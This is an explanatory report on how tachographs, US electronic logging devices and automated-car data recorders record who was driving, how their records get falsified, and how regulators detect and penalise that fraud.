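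In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson judged that he had "mostly predicted the problems correctly" and that digital tachographs were no improvement on the earlier ones. He was assessing his own forecast, and he concedes that nobody collected statistics comparing fraud on the two kinds of device. He relies on officials' view that unrealistic journeys were about as easy to spot as before, while cheating equipment had become harder to find.

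Other observers disagreed. According to the Commission's 2011 assessment, enforcement bodies widely agreed that the digital device was a great improvement, though the assessment also includes several pages on the device's weaknesses. About two years after the launch, Sally Thornley of the Freight Transport Association, a British trade body, told Commercial Motor that she knew of no pending cases of drivers trying to cheat a digital tachograph. Her advice centre had handled 30,000 queries the previous year. The lack of known cases could mean there was little fraud or that inspectors had not yet learned to find it.

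Sales figures are also mixed evidence on whether digital tachographs were harder to cheat. About 20% of the fleet had them by 2008, more than Anderson expected, and he suspected that some operators had switched early because the new devices were easier to cheat. Commercial Motor reported that other operators had bought trucks with paper-chart tachographs just before the deadline to put off the change.

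### Sensors, cards, units and workshops

Before the 2011 assessment, two European networks of police and inspectors, TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route, gave the Commission informal estimates that about 40% of fraud involved driver cards and about 30% involved interference with the sensor.

Some drivers use a colleague's card, and some have more than one card of their own, issued by different countries. The EU has a messaging system, TACHOnet, that lets national authorities check whether a driver already has a card. In early 2011 Portugal and Denmark had not connected to it, and Lithuania was answering fewer than 70% of requests. Sharing data became compulsory in 2018, but Anderson wrote in 2020 that the system did not seem to work very well.

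The Commission also proposed merging the driver card with the driving licence. In Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters*, James Firth of the Freight Transport Association called card misuse a serious security issue and welcomed the idea.

Drivers can also destroy a card, along with its copy of the record. They are then allowed to drive for 15 days while they wait for a replacement. Static electricity causes perhaps 1% of cards to fail each year, so it is hard to prosecute a driver who does this only occasionally.

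Anderson warned in 1998 about tachographs with modified software and complete counterfeits. About thirty inspectors met in Bordeaux in 2019, and their agenda included software fraud as a new form of tachograph fraud, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2023).

Complicit workshops are the most serious weakness because they can defeat several protections at once, and their cards can erase evidence. When the digital system began, the authorities chose its workshops from those that had serviced analogue tachographs and tried to exclude any with a history of fraud. The Joint Research Centre estimated that around 30% of the analogue workshops had such a history.

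An honest workshop can also become dependent on a large customer after its approval, and some hauliers own the workshops that calibrate their trucks. Ordinary audits rarely catch this kind of fraud. Dutch inspectors had more success when they turned up at random just after a calibration and asked the workshop to repeat it in front of them. The Commission's 2011 reform proposed unannounced audits and rules against conflicts of interest. Firth worried that the proposals would stop operators from calibrating in-house, at a time when Britain wanted companies to take more responsibility for their own compliance.

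In Britain, mechanics must pass a criminal records check to get a workshop card. Anderson points out that the courts often convict the company rather than the mechanic, and that its owners can then set up another company.

### How common is it?

Nobody has measured how many tachograph records in the EU are false. The available figures are either counts of what inspectors found or estimates by experienced people. The later figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) and the two staff documents on social rules. These documents give manipulation and misuse as a share of all offences, so the rates per 100 vehicles below are approximate, calculated from the published totals.

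| Period and place | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1998 | 5–10% of drivers offend persistently and about half occasionally | Consensus of informed people whom Anderson consulted |
| EU, 2007–08 | About 3 equipment offences per 100 roadside checks | 300,000 offences in nine million checks |
| UK, before 2011 | Fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of roadside checks | Informal information from the two enforcement networks |
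| EU, 2011 | 2% of the fleet in breach of tachograph rules | The Commission's working assumption |
| EU, 2019–20 | About 1.3 manipulation or misuse offences per 100 vehicles checked | 4% of 1.36 million roadside offences; 4.1 million vehicles |
| EU, 2021–22 | About 2.6 such offences per 100 vehicles checked | 6% of 1.53 million roadside offences; 3.6 million vehicles |

These rows do not form a trend. The 2007–08 figure covers offences "concerning recording equipment", a category that in later reports includes devices that had broken. One truck can also account for several offences. The Commission's assumption for 2011 does not match its own total of 45,000 vehicles, since 2% of the six million with tachographs would be 120,000.

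Inspectors tend to stop trucks that look suspicious, which makes fraud seem more common than it is. They also miss many tachograph offences, which has the opposite effect. Exceeding the driving limit leaves a record that inspectors can find, but successful tampering makes the record look lawful. The Commission assumed that offences against the driving rules as a whole were about twice as frequent among the vehicles checked as in the full fleet, and it made a smaller correction for tachograph offences because so many go undetected.

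Hidden equipment is hard to find at the roadside, and a full examination usually needs a workshop. The Joint Research Centre described French cases in which officers stopped trucks at night and saw clear signs of fraud, but could not have the trucks examined until the next day. Unless the officers immobilised the truck, the driver had all night to remove the evidence.

The national figures depend heavily on how each country carries out inspections. In 2019–20, manipulation and misuse made up 62% of the offences found at the roadside in Denmark, against 4% across the EU. Differences in drivers' honesty are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Denmark reported only eight control officers in that period, all trained to analyse digital tachographs, and found relatively few offences of any kind. Malta's 39% in 2021–22 came from checks on just 22 vehicles.

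In the Netherlands, manipulation and misuse accounted for 35% of roadside offences in 2021–22. The country also moved most of its checks from the road to company premises, raising the share of working days checked there from 14% to 69%. Offences involving recording equipment made up 53% of those found there. Across the EU, equipment offences found at company premises rose from 26,926 to 192,810 between the two reporting periods. Some of that increase probably reflects changes in where inspectors looked, and the total includes faulty devices as well as manipulated ones.

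The EU-wide share of roadside offences due to manipulation and misuse has also fluctuated, falling from 14% in 2017–18 to 4% in 2019–20 and then rising to 6%. Most countries stopped inspections for several months in 2020 because of Covid-19.

These figures don't show whether the smart tachograph has reduced fraud. Countries identified only 2% of the vehicles checked in 2021–22 as having one. Several countries reported none and may have counted smart tachographs as ordinary digital ones. The second version did not become compulsory until 2023.

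### Detection and penalties

Anderson found in 1998 that inspectors usually detected tampering by noticing an impossible journey, and only rarely by finding the equipment used to tamper. For example, a truck cannot have covered 800 kilometres in a shift that its tachograph recorded as mostly rest. To notice the discrepancy, an inspector needs some evidence of the journey that the haulier does not control.

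Countries check tachograph data against different records. British officials compare a sample of recorded journeys with sightings from number-plate cameras, and look more closely at a company when the two disagree. Italy has used motorway toll records to prosecute drivers. Germany encouraged systems that reconcile tachograph data with fuel, delivery and payroll records, while Dutch inspectors prefer to audit these records at the company's offices. The haulier holds many of these records too, but falsifying all of them consistently is much harder than falsifying one device.

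These checks need trained officers, and the number trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 in 2019–20 to 17,081 in 2021–22. Excluding Italy, which supplied a figure only for the second period, the fall is about 22%. The number of reading devices fell from about 13,000 to 8,336, but Belgium's drop from 3,518 to 132 is so abrupt that it may partly reflect how the country counted.

Digital signatures have been less decisive in court than their designers might have hoped. Judges received them as long strings of characters on small printouts, with no approved equipment for checking them, so the police fell back on ordinary procedures for handling evidence. When they raid a haulier, they copy the company's disk and seal the copies in evidence bags, with one for the defence and another for any appeal. A paper log shows who made the copies, so the court can rely on a documented chain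 of custody as well as the signatures.

Penalties have varied widely between member states. A Commission review in 2009 found that fines for the most serious offences against the road transport rules ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. Only 15 of the 27 member states explicitly authorised officers to immobilise the vehicle, and seven allowed prison sentences.

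Changes in procedure can matter more than the size of the fine. British officers could once fine drivers on the spot only for an offence in progress, even if the tachograph showed earlier ones, and foreign drivers ordered to appear in court often failed to turn up. In March 2018, Britain allowed on-the-spot fines for earlier offences too, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold, although the devices in the trucks had not changed.

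Badly chosen penalties can undermine a recorder, as they did in Italy. Italian authorities told the Commission that the fine for having no driving records was much lower than the fines for other offences the records might reveal. Drivers and operators therefore had a reason to claim they had no records. In 2019–20, missing or deficient driving records made up 69% of the offences that Italian inspectors found at company premises.

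## How did US electronic logs come to be falsified?

US law also requires most long-distance truck drivers to use an automatic recorder, but it has largely let manufacturers certify their own devices. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, publishes a list of the electronic logging devices (ELDs) that vendors have registered. In November 2026 it removed more than a hundred devices from the list in one day, and accused some vendors of altering drivers' recorded hours for trucking companies that used their products.

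After ten hours off, a US truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. Drivers also may not drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days. Before electronic logging devices (ELDs), most drivers recorded these hours on paper. Lockridge (2026) notes in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that paper logs had a reputation as "comic books".

### What the device records and who may change it

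FMCSA (2015) gave most trucking companies, which US law calls carriers, until 18 December 2017 to install electronic logging devices (ELDs). Carriers with an older type of automatic recorder had two more years. Drivers can still use paper logs if they need a log on no more than eight days in any 30, or if their truck predates the 2000 model year.

An ELD connects to the engine's computer and records when the engine is on, when the truck is moving, how far the truck has gone and how many hours the engine has run. Once the truck passes a set speed, which can be no higher than five miles an hour, the ELD automatically switches the driver's status to "driving". It stores the time and location at every change of status, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving. Many ELDs consist of a small unit plugged into the truck and an app on a phone or tablet.

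Engine data cannot show what a driver does while parked, so the driver has to enter whether that time was rest or work, such as loading. FMCSA therefore still requires carriers to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's day, including dispatch records, receipts and payroll records, so that an investigator can compare them with the log.

Drivers may correct their own logs, and carriers may propose corrections. Every edit needs an explanatory note, and the driver must confirm any change the carrier proposes. Neither may shorten driving time that the ELD recorded automatically. They may reassign driving time to another driver only to correct a mistake, for example when two drivers share a truck and the wrong one was logged in. If somebody drives without logging in, the ELD stores the trip under an "unidentified driver", and the carrier must either assign it to someone or explain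 it. The ELD must keep the original entries alongside the edited ones for at least six months, according to FMCSA's *Technical FAQ's* (2018).

FMCSA presented these limits as protecting drivers from their employers, who might press a tired driver to keep driving and might later alter the log to hide it. The limits work less well when the driver, the carrier and the vendor all gain from a false record.

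At the roadside, the driver sends the log to the inspector over the internet or through a Bluetooth or USB connection. The ELD must also be able to display or print the log in case the connection fails. Inspectors open the file in a program called eRODS, which retrieves and displays the data so that they can analyse the driver's hours (Federal Register, 2024). FMCSA's *ELD Registration and Certification* requires each file to have an authentication value that includes a hash of data in the file. This value can help to reveal a change made after the ELD produced the file, but not a false entry that the vendor's software put there.

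### Who decides that a device complies

Vendors have been able to certify and register their own products since February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. The rule took effect that month, 22 months before most carriers needed a device, so self-certification gave the market time to develop. It also spared vendors the cost of outside tests. American carmakers similarly certify their own cars against federal safety standards.

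FMCSA published test procedures, but vendors did not have to use them. A place on FMCSA's device list therefore meant only that the vendor had declared its product compliant. *FMCSA creates new review process for electronic logging devices* (Truckers News, 2025) described the listed devices as "not necessarily approved by the FMCSA". Removing a product was harder than registering one because the 2015 rule, to give vendors due process, required FMCSA to notify the vendor of the problem and follow a set procedure first.

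Canada, which made ELDs compulsory in June 2021, uses independent certification. A government-accredited body tests each device against the national technical standard before carriers may use it. This is closer to the type approval the EU requires for tachographs.

Self-certification was especially risky here because the vendor's software is supposed to block forbidden edits and preserve the original entries, but the carrier, which chooses and pays the vendor, may want to make those edits. An honest vendor can lose customers to a more accommodating one, and until December 2025 FMCSA did little to check vendors before listing their products.

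### Edits, invented drivers and renamed devices

The most direct kind of fraud is an improper edit by the carrier or the vendor. *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (Lockridge, 2026) lists allegations that FMCSA made in November 2026. The agency alleged that some vendors let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the trucks were on the road, and that others uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections.

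Some of the resulting logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, the same kind of impossible journey that gives away tachograph fraud.

Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports allegations against Extra Mile International, a carrier with about 200 trucks. Its drivers said in sworn declarations that an on-demand log-editing service routinely gave them extra hours. Court documents and Overdrive's own reporting linked the alleged scheme to a product called Phoenix ELD.

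A second kind of fraud uses an invented driver. Two drivers can lawfully keep a truck moving for most of the day by taking turns, so a carrier can add a fictitious co-driver to make one person's excessive hours look like a team's, even when all the truck's movements in the log are genuine.

Vendors have also re-registered revoked devices. FMCSA blamed its old process, telling Transport Topics that the process had led to "repeated revocations and costly, inconvenient replacements for carriers." Overdrive found that two of the products FMCSA revoked in May 2026, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, had the same address and owners as Phoenix ELD.

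Ordinary business practice makes a renamed device hard to spot. In the list of removals on FMCSA's *News and Events* (2026) page for November, eight entries from seven providers have the same device identifier, WLI001. Seven more, from four other providers, have the identifier HOS001. The most likely explanation is that many companies sell the same technology under their own brands. This is legitimate, but it means a new name on the list may not be a new product.

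FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* quotes inspectors as saying they met ELD fraud "every shift, at least once or twice." That suggests the problem is widespread, but it can't be turned into a national rate, for the same reasons that the European roadside figures can't.

### The crash near Williamsburg

At 1:36 a.m. on 16 December 2022, a truck travelling at 65–70 mph on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia, hit the back of a bus going 20–25 mph. Three people on the bus died and the other 20 were injured. The truck belonged to Triton Logistics, a carrier with 247 trucks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, later found that Triton had created fictitious drivers in its ELD system.

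NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024) attributes the crash to the truck driver's fatigue. Video from the truck showed it crossing the edge line nine times in the three minutes before the crash. The driver neither braked nor steered away, although an alert driver could probably have recognised the danger about five seconds before the impact. Among other problems, the bus was poorly maintained, which may have slowed it down.

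On the day of the crash, Triton gave the NTSB the ELD data, which showed two drivers sharing the truck. The driver told police that he had dropped his colleague at a truck stop shortly before the crash. But the two ELD accounts had nearly identical usernames and the same Alabama licence number. Investigators traced the man the driver had named, a local driver whom Triton had dismissed eight days before the crash. He said he had never met the driver or been in the truck with him.

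Three days after the crash, Triton uploaded the data to FMCSA's eRODS system. The data now listed a Virginia licence number for the supposed colleague. Triton said it had reviewed the data and corrected improper information, but the NTSB thought the company might have been trying to hide the false account. The NTSB could see the change only because it already had the earlier copy. It could not establish who made the change, because the ELD rule requires devices to track edits to duty records but not to usernames or licence numbers.

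The driver said that when he ran out of hours, Triton's staff would log him out and log in somebody else, and he would keep driving. Four former Triton drivers described a similar arrangement. The manager of the department responsible for drivers' hours denied creating extra accounts for drivers, and the chief executive could not explain the false login. The NTSB was not persuaded, because only that department could create accounts. Triton also paid drivers by the mile, which gave them a financial reason to cooperate.

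The ELD accurately recorded when and where the truck moved, and the NTSB worked out the driver's real hours by combining the two accounts. He had been on duty for about 75 hours in seven days. He had broken the 14-hour limit four times and the 11-hour limit three times, and had exceeded the 70-hour limit by more than four hours. A more secure connection to the engine would have made no difference, because the false information was the name of the person driving.

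At the time of the crash, inspectors were ordering Triton's drivers off the road in 2.5% of inspections, against a national average of 6%. A federal scoring system had flagged the company for unsafe driving since December 2021, but FMCSA had never carried out a comprehensive review at Triton's offices. RoadStar, the vendor of Triton's ELDs, had certified its own product.

FMCSA fined Triton $36,170 for falsifying records, exceeding driving limits and failing to arrange an alcohol test after the crash. It also lowered the company's safety rating to "conditional", which still allowed it to operate. The NTSB recommended that carriers' ELD software keep an audit log showing who logged each driver in and when, who edited the log, and every change to licence numbers and the list of active drivers. This was partly meant to deter falsification, since staff would know that the system attributed each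 change to them.

It also advised Triton to compare logs with other records, such as payroll. If two people had really shared the truck, Triton should have been paying both for the miles. A single driver with a fictitious partner would probably have had unusually large pay cheques.

### FMCSA's response

FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers' ELDs* reports that FMCSA changed its ELD registration process in December 2025, and that the NTSB had warned it the year before to tighten its requirements. CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* (2025) links the change to reports of blatant tampering earlier in 2025.

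Before adding a device to the list, FMCSA now verifies the vendor's contact details and the device's specifications and pictures. It also compares each application with devices that are active, inactive, revoked or awaiting a decision. It does not require tests by an independent body. These checks, especially the comparison, might have exposed a revoked product under a new name, but they would not have exposed a carrier like Triton that invents drivers on a working device.

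Roadside enforcement has changed as well. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of inspectors and industry, sets the criteria for ordering a driver or truck off the road. Overdrive reports that wholly fabricated logs recently became grounds for such an order, though inspectors have trouble detecting them. In May 2026, the alliance's annual inspection campaign, Roadcheck, focused on tampering with electronic logging devices.

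FMCSA also removed products from the list more often. When it revokes a device, carriers have up to 60 days to replace it. Until they do, drivers go back to simple logging software or paper logs, which the ELD rule was meant to replace. After the deadline, inspectors order anyone still using the device off the road. A vendor that corrects the faults can get its product reinstated.

### How many devices has FMCSA removed?

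Published counts of removed devices disagree, partly because only some include devices that vendors withdrew themselves. The largest removal came on 12 November 2026. FMCSA listed 121 revoked devices, and FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) used that number, while the title of FMCSA's press release gave 133. Lockridge explains that providers voluntarily withdrew the other 12. On 18 November FMCSA reinstated one of the revoked products, FORZA ELD, which left 132 off the list.

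FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) reports 38 ELD revocations in 2025. FreightWaves' earlier *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) reports 34 by early December, a 62% increase from 21 in all of 2024.

A total of 62 devices removed in 2025 would not fit the later figures either. FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) reports 27 removals between January and 4 March 2026, which would bring the total to 89. But CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) gives only 79 from January 2025 to 20 May 2026.

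The figure of 38 doesn't quite match FMCSA's notice, *Removed ELDs December 30 2025*, which covers five more devices and would bring the 34 to 39. A reinstatement could explain the difference. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Are You Using One of These Revoked ELDs?* (2026) reports that FMCSA revoked eight devices within two weeks that winter and then reinstated two.

| Period | Devices revoked | Basis |
|---|---|---|
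| 2024 | 21 | FreightWaves |
| 2025 | 38 | FreightWaves |
| 1 January to 20 May 2026 | About 41 | CDLLife's total of 79 since January 2025, minus the 38 |
| June to August 2026 | At least 16 | FMCSA notices covering 23 June, 9 July and 6 August |
| 12 November 2026 | 121 | FMCSA; excludes 12 that providers withdrew |

Other totals are harder to reconcile. By early December 2025, Truckers News had counted "some 23" removals that year, while FreightWaves had counted 34. In an article on the vetting overhaul, FreightWaves reported that FMCSA had revoked 308 devices by then, far more than the yearly counts for 2024 and 2025 suggest. That figure may count from the start of the mandate and include voluntary withdrawals.

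None of these totals is a count of fraudulent devices. FMCSA gave the same reason for all 121 revocations in November: the companies had failed to meet the minimum technical requirements. Its administrator, Derek Barrs, said that carriers needed to know that every listed device was "compliant, secure, and actively supported", so some of the products may have been obsolete or neglected. The jump from 38 revocations in 2025 to 121 in a single day also reflects how hard FMCSA was looking, and does not show that fraud had tripled.

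### The case for independent testing

The November removals had support from both the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents carriers, and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), whose members include drivers with their own trucks (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). OOIDA supported the removals even though it had fought the government's earlier attempt to require electronic recorders. Both organisations have members who lose business to competitors that ignore the limits.

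Four days after the removals, ATA published a plan with six recommendations. The main one is to replace self-certification with independent certification, on the Canadian model. ATA also recommends better fraud detection and closer oversight of vendors. It believes FMCSA could carry out three of the six recommendations fairly quickly, without new regulations.

An independent laboratory could check whether a device lets a carrier shorten automatically recorded driving time, and whether it keeps the original entries. Confirming that the vendor still sells the version that passed would be harder, because vendors can update an app at any time. A test before sale also wouldn't cover what a vendor's support staff do afterwards. So the recommendations on fraud detection and oversight matter as much as the change in certification, and even with both, an audit log of the kind the NTSB proposed would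 still be necessary.

### Did electronic logs make the roads safer?

FMCSA predicted in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. The best-known test of that prediction, *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), compared carriers of different sizes before and after the mandate. Most of the largest carriers already used electronic logs, so the mandate changed little for them and they could serve as a comparison group for the small carriers that had to switch.

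Recorded violations of the hours limits fell after the mandate, especially among small carriers. The number of crashes did not fall noticeably, and drivers for small carriers committed more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding. Scott and colleagues suggest that drivers who could no longer work past the limits tried to cover the same distance in less time.

The comparison with large carriers makes this more convincing than a before-and-after count, because changes in traffic or the economy would tend to affect both groups. But the two groups do different kinds of work, and the study covers only the early period of the mandate. Crashes are also rare enough that a modest improvement could be hard to detect. The compliance finding comes from roadside inspections, and an inspector who accepts a falsified log will count the driver as compliant. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore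 be better concealment.

ATA's plan cites a CVSA analysis that found a 56% higher rate of reportable crashes at fleets with ELD tampering violations. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, and the Williamsburg crash shows how tampering can lead to it, but the figure is a correlation. A company willing to falsify logs may also neglect its brakes, hire less experienced drivers or set unrealistic delivery times, and any of these could cause crashes even if the logs were accurate.

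The way officials choose trucks for inspection could also inflate the figure. FMCSA gives each carrier a score from 1 to 100, based partly on its safety record, and inspectors are more likely to stop trucks from carriers with high scores. Triton's score rose from 61 at the time of the crash to 97 in February 2024. Its trucks had 211 roadside inspections after FMCSA's review, three of which resulted in violations for false logs. A crash can therefore lead to more inspections, which find more tampering. To separate the effects, a study would need to compare fleets that do similar work and have had similar numbers of inspections.

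### Drivers' objections: surveillance and cost

Many drivers objected to a device that would record their location throughout the working day. FMCSA issued its first rule on electronic recorders in 2010. OOIDA challenged it, and a federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011 because the agency had not adequately addressed the risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers.

The 2015 rule therefore prohibits a carrier from using ELD data to push a driver into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or tired. Drivers can file a written complaint, and a carrier that breaks the prohibition faces a penalty on top of the one for the underlying violation. An ELD that is part of a driver messaging system must have a mute function, so that a dispatcher cannot keep waking someone in the sleeping compartment.

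The rule also limits the accuracy of recorded locations to about a mile while a driver is working and about ten miles during personal use of the truck. OOIDA sued again, arguing among other things that the rule amounted to an unreasonable search. The same appeals court rejected that challenge in 2016, holding that the government has more freedom to inspect a heavily regulated industry such as trucking.

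FMCSA's *General FAQ's* (2017) also says that the agency does not keep ELD data unless there is a violation, and that carriers must store their own records in a way that protects drivers' privacy. This limits government surveillance but also means that FMCSA usually has no earlier copy of a log that looked lawful when an inspector saw it. If the carrier or vendor changes the log later, investigators may have nothing to compare it with. They had an earlier copy in the Williamsburg case because the NTSB obtained one on the day of the crash.

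FMCSA estimated that the mandate would cost about $1.84 billion a year in 2013 prices. New devices would account for $1.03 billion, and most of the rest was carriers' cost of complying with the hours limits. The agency estimated the benefits at $3.01 billion, of which $2.44 billion came from reduced paperwork and only $572 million from fewer crashes. The safety benefits alone would cover less than a third of the cost, so the case for the mandate depended heavily on the value of the time that drivers and office staff would no longer spend on paper logs.

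Owner-operators buy their own devices and have to pay for a replacement if FMCSA revokes one. The agency's guidance makes carriers responsible for checking that their device is still registered. Carriers that had bought one of the 121 devices revoked in November 2026 had until 12 January 2027 to replace it, even if they had never falsified a log.

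## How do cars record whether a human or the automation was driving?

Tachographs and electronic logging devices record how long a person has been driving. If a car can steer and brake by itself, an investigator also needs to know whether the driver or the automation was in control at a particular moment. UN rules require some automated cars to record this. US federal regulators rely mainly on manufacturers to report crashes.

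The rules depend on how much the automation does. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the automation does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody needs to be ready to take over while the automation is driving.

### The UN recorder

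UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed without further input from the driver. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires every car with such a system to have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. It must store the following events, with the causes where they apply:

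| Event | Causes or details the recorder must distinguish |
|---|---|
| Automation switched on | None |
| Automation switched off | Driver used the off control, turned the wheel, or held the wheel while braking or accelerating |
| Request for the driver to take over | Planned event, such as a motorway exit; unplanned event, such as roadworks; driver unresponsive, absent or unbelted; system failure; driver braked, accelerated or used the indicator |
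| System reduced or suppressed the driver's input | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre, for example when the driver ignores a request to take over | Start |
| Collision, or a signal that triggers the crash recorder | Each has its own entry |
| Severe failure | In the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle |
| Lane change or deliberate lane crossing | Start and end, mostly needed only if an emergency or collision follows within 30 seconds; abandoned lane changes |

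Each entry has a date and a time to the second. The software version present at the time of each event must also be clearly identifiable.

Suppose a driver switches on the automation at 08:10:00 on a motorway. At 08:31:20 the system detects roadworks and requests a takeover, at 08:31:26 the driver turns the wheel, and at 08:31:27 the car hits a barrier. An investigator could see from the record that the automation had driven for more than 21 minutes and that the driver had taken control about a second before the impact.

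The clock only has to be accurate to within one second, so an investigator could not tell exactly how long the driver had to react. If several events have the same timestamp, the record must at least show their order.

The recorder stores changes of control, so the investigator has to infer the mode between them. In this example, the evidence that the automation was driving at 08:20 is an entry at 08:10 with no later entry. If the recorder missed a deactivation, a human driver's mistakes would look like the automation's.

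In 2022 the UN working party responsible for automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Others could use the data to settle liability, but that was not a main purpose.

### How it differs from a crash recorder

Many cars also have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, when a crash triggers it. This basic crash data can show that a car braked too late, but it may not show whether a person or the automation was responsible for braking. The DSSAD also records changes of control on journeys that end safely.

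Regulation 157 requires that, after a crash, an investigator be able to download the EDR data together with the DSSAD's events and their causes from at least the 30 seconds before the trigger. If the DSSAD recorded no events in those 30 seconds, the download must include at least the last activation or deactivation since the car was started.

Investigators must be able to read the DSSAD through the car's standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and remain retrievable if the main power supply fails. National law can require the combined download to leave out the date, the time and anything that identifies the car or its owner, to protect privacy. The investigator would then see only how long before the crash each event occurred.

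The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity, but the manufacturer must document how much the recorder holds. A full recorder overwrites its oldest entries first. According to a footnote, the working party was considering a figure of 2,500 timestamps, equivalent to six months of use, or about 14 a day.

### Protection against manipulation

A single sentence in the DSSAD section requires "adequate protection against manipulation" of stored data, including erasure, and gives "anti-tampering design" as an example. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this protection before an authority approves the vehicle type. The approval process resembles the tachograph's, but Regulation 157 does not prescribe seals, signatures or encryption for the stored data, or require anyone to keep a second copy.

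The rules may be lighter partly because the incentives differ. A haulier can profit from a false tachograph record every week, while a car owner has little reason to alter a DSSAD until after a crash. The driver might then want the record to show that the automation was on, and the manufacturer might want it to show the opposite. The manufacturer also designed the recorder and knows far more about it than the driver.

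The recorder must be able to signal to the driving system that it is working. A manufacturer can use that signal to keep the automation from starting when the recorder isn't working, which would prevent some gaps in the records.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted another amendment to the regulation in June 2025, a supplement mainly about when cars may change lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by the British research company TRL, describes plans for such recorders under a broader UN regulation on automated driving, which was still being prepared at the time. The emerging expectations it lists include secure storage for a defined period, standardised access and protection against tampering.

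### Germany and China

Germany legislated before the UN did, adding section 63a to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The section requires cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and satellite position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover, or the system develops a technical fault. Unlike the UN regulation, section 63a requires a location, but it does not mention the software version.

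The German law is also more specific about who may see the data. Authorities that deal with traffic offences can request it, and the car's owner must arrange access for people who need it to pursue or defend a claim after an accident. Under section 63a, the data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The AI Act instead requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

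China's mandatory national standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets technical requirements and test methods for data recorders in vehicles with automated driving. It covers what the recorders record, how they store and protect the data, and how investigators retrieve it. The UN requirements, by contrast, are one section of a regulation on lane keeping.

### Why NHTSA counts the last 30 seconds

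The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires a report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles at Level 3 and above, companies must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must report many less serious crashes monthly.

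These duties apply if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch it on during that period counts even if the system rejected the attempt.

Checking only whether the automation was on at the moment of impact could miss crashes in which it had done almost all the driving. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

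That finding illustrates the reason for the 30-second test but did not prompt it. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) shows that the test was already in NHTSA's first order in June 2021, a year earlier. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the period allows for the time a handover takes and for "potential mode confusion", when a driver is mistaken about whether the automation is on. The agency also wants to keep new reports comparable with old ones. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and has invited more research on how long the period should be.

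A record that shows only "manual" at impact would be misleading if Autopilot disengaged less than a second earlier, because the driver would have had almost no chance to react. Late disengagement does not prove that Tesla designed Autopilot to avoid blame, since a system may disengage because it has detected a situation it cannot handle.

The 30-second test can also mislead in the other direction. If a driver switches off the automation, drives normally for 20 seconds, then runs a red light and crashes, the crash still counts as one with the automation engaged. The report is a reason to examine those 30 seconds.

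More detailed records can answer that question. In a later document from the same Tesla investigation, NHTSA used EDR data and vehicle logs to reconstruct drivers' responses in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

### How far to trust the manufacturers' reports

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. It must report a crash it learns of from a complaint, lawsuit or news story, even before its own data confirms the crash.

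NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies had classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems (Level 3 or above), and vice versa. The type of automation in a car should be much easier to establish than what the automation was doing at the moment of a crash.

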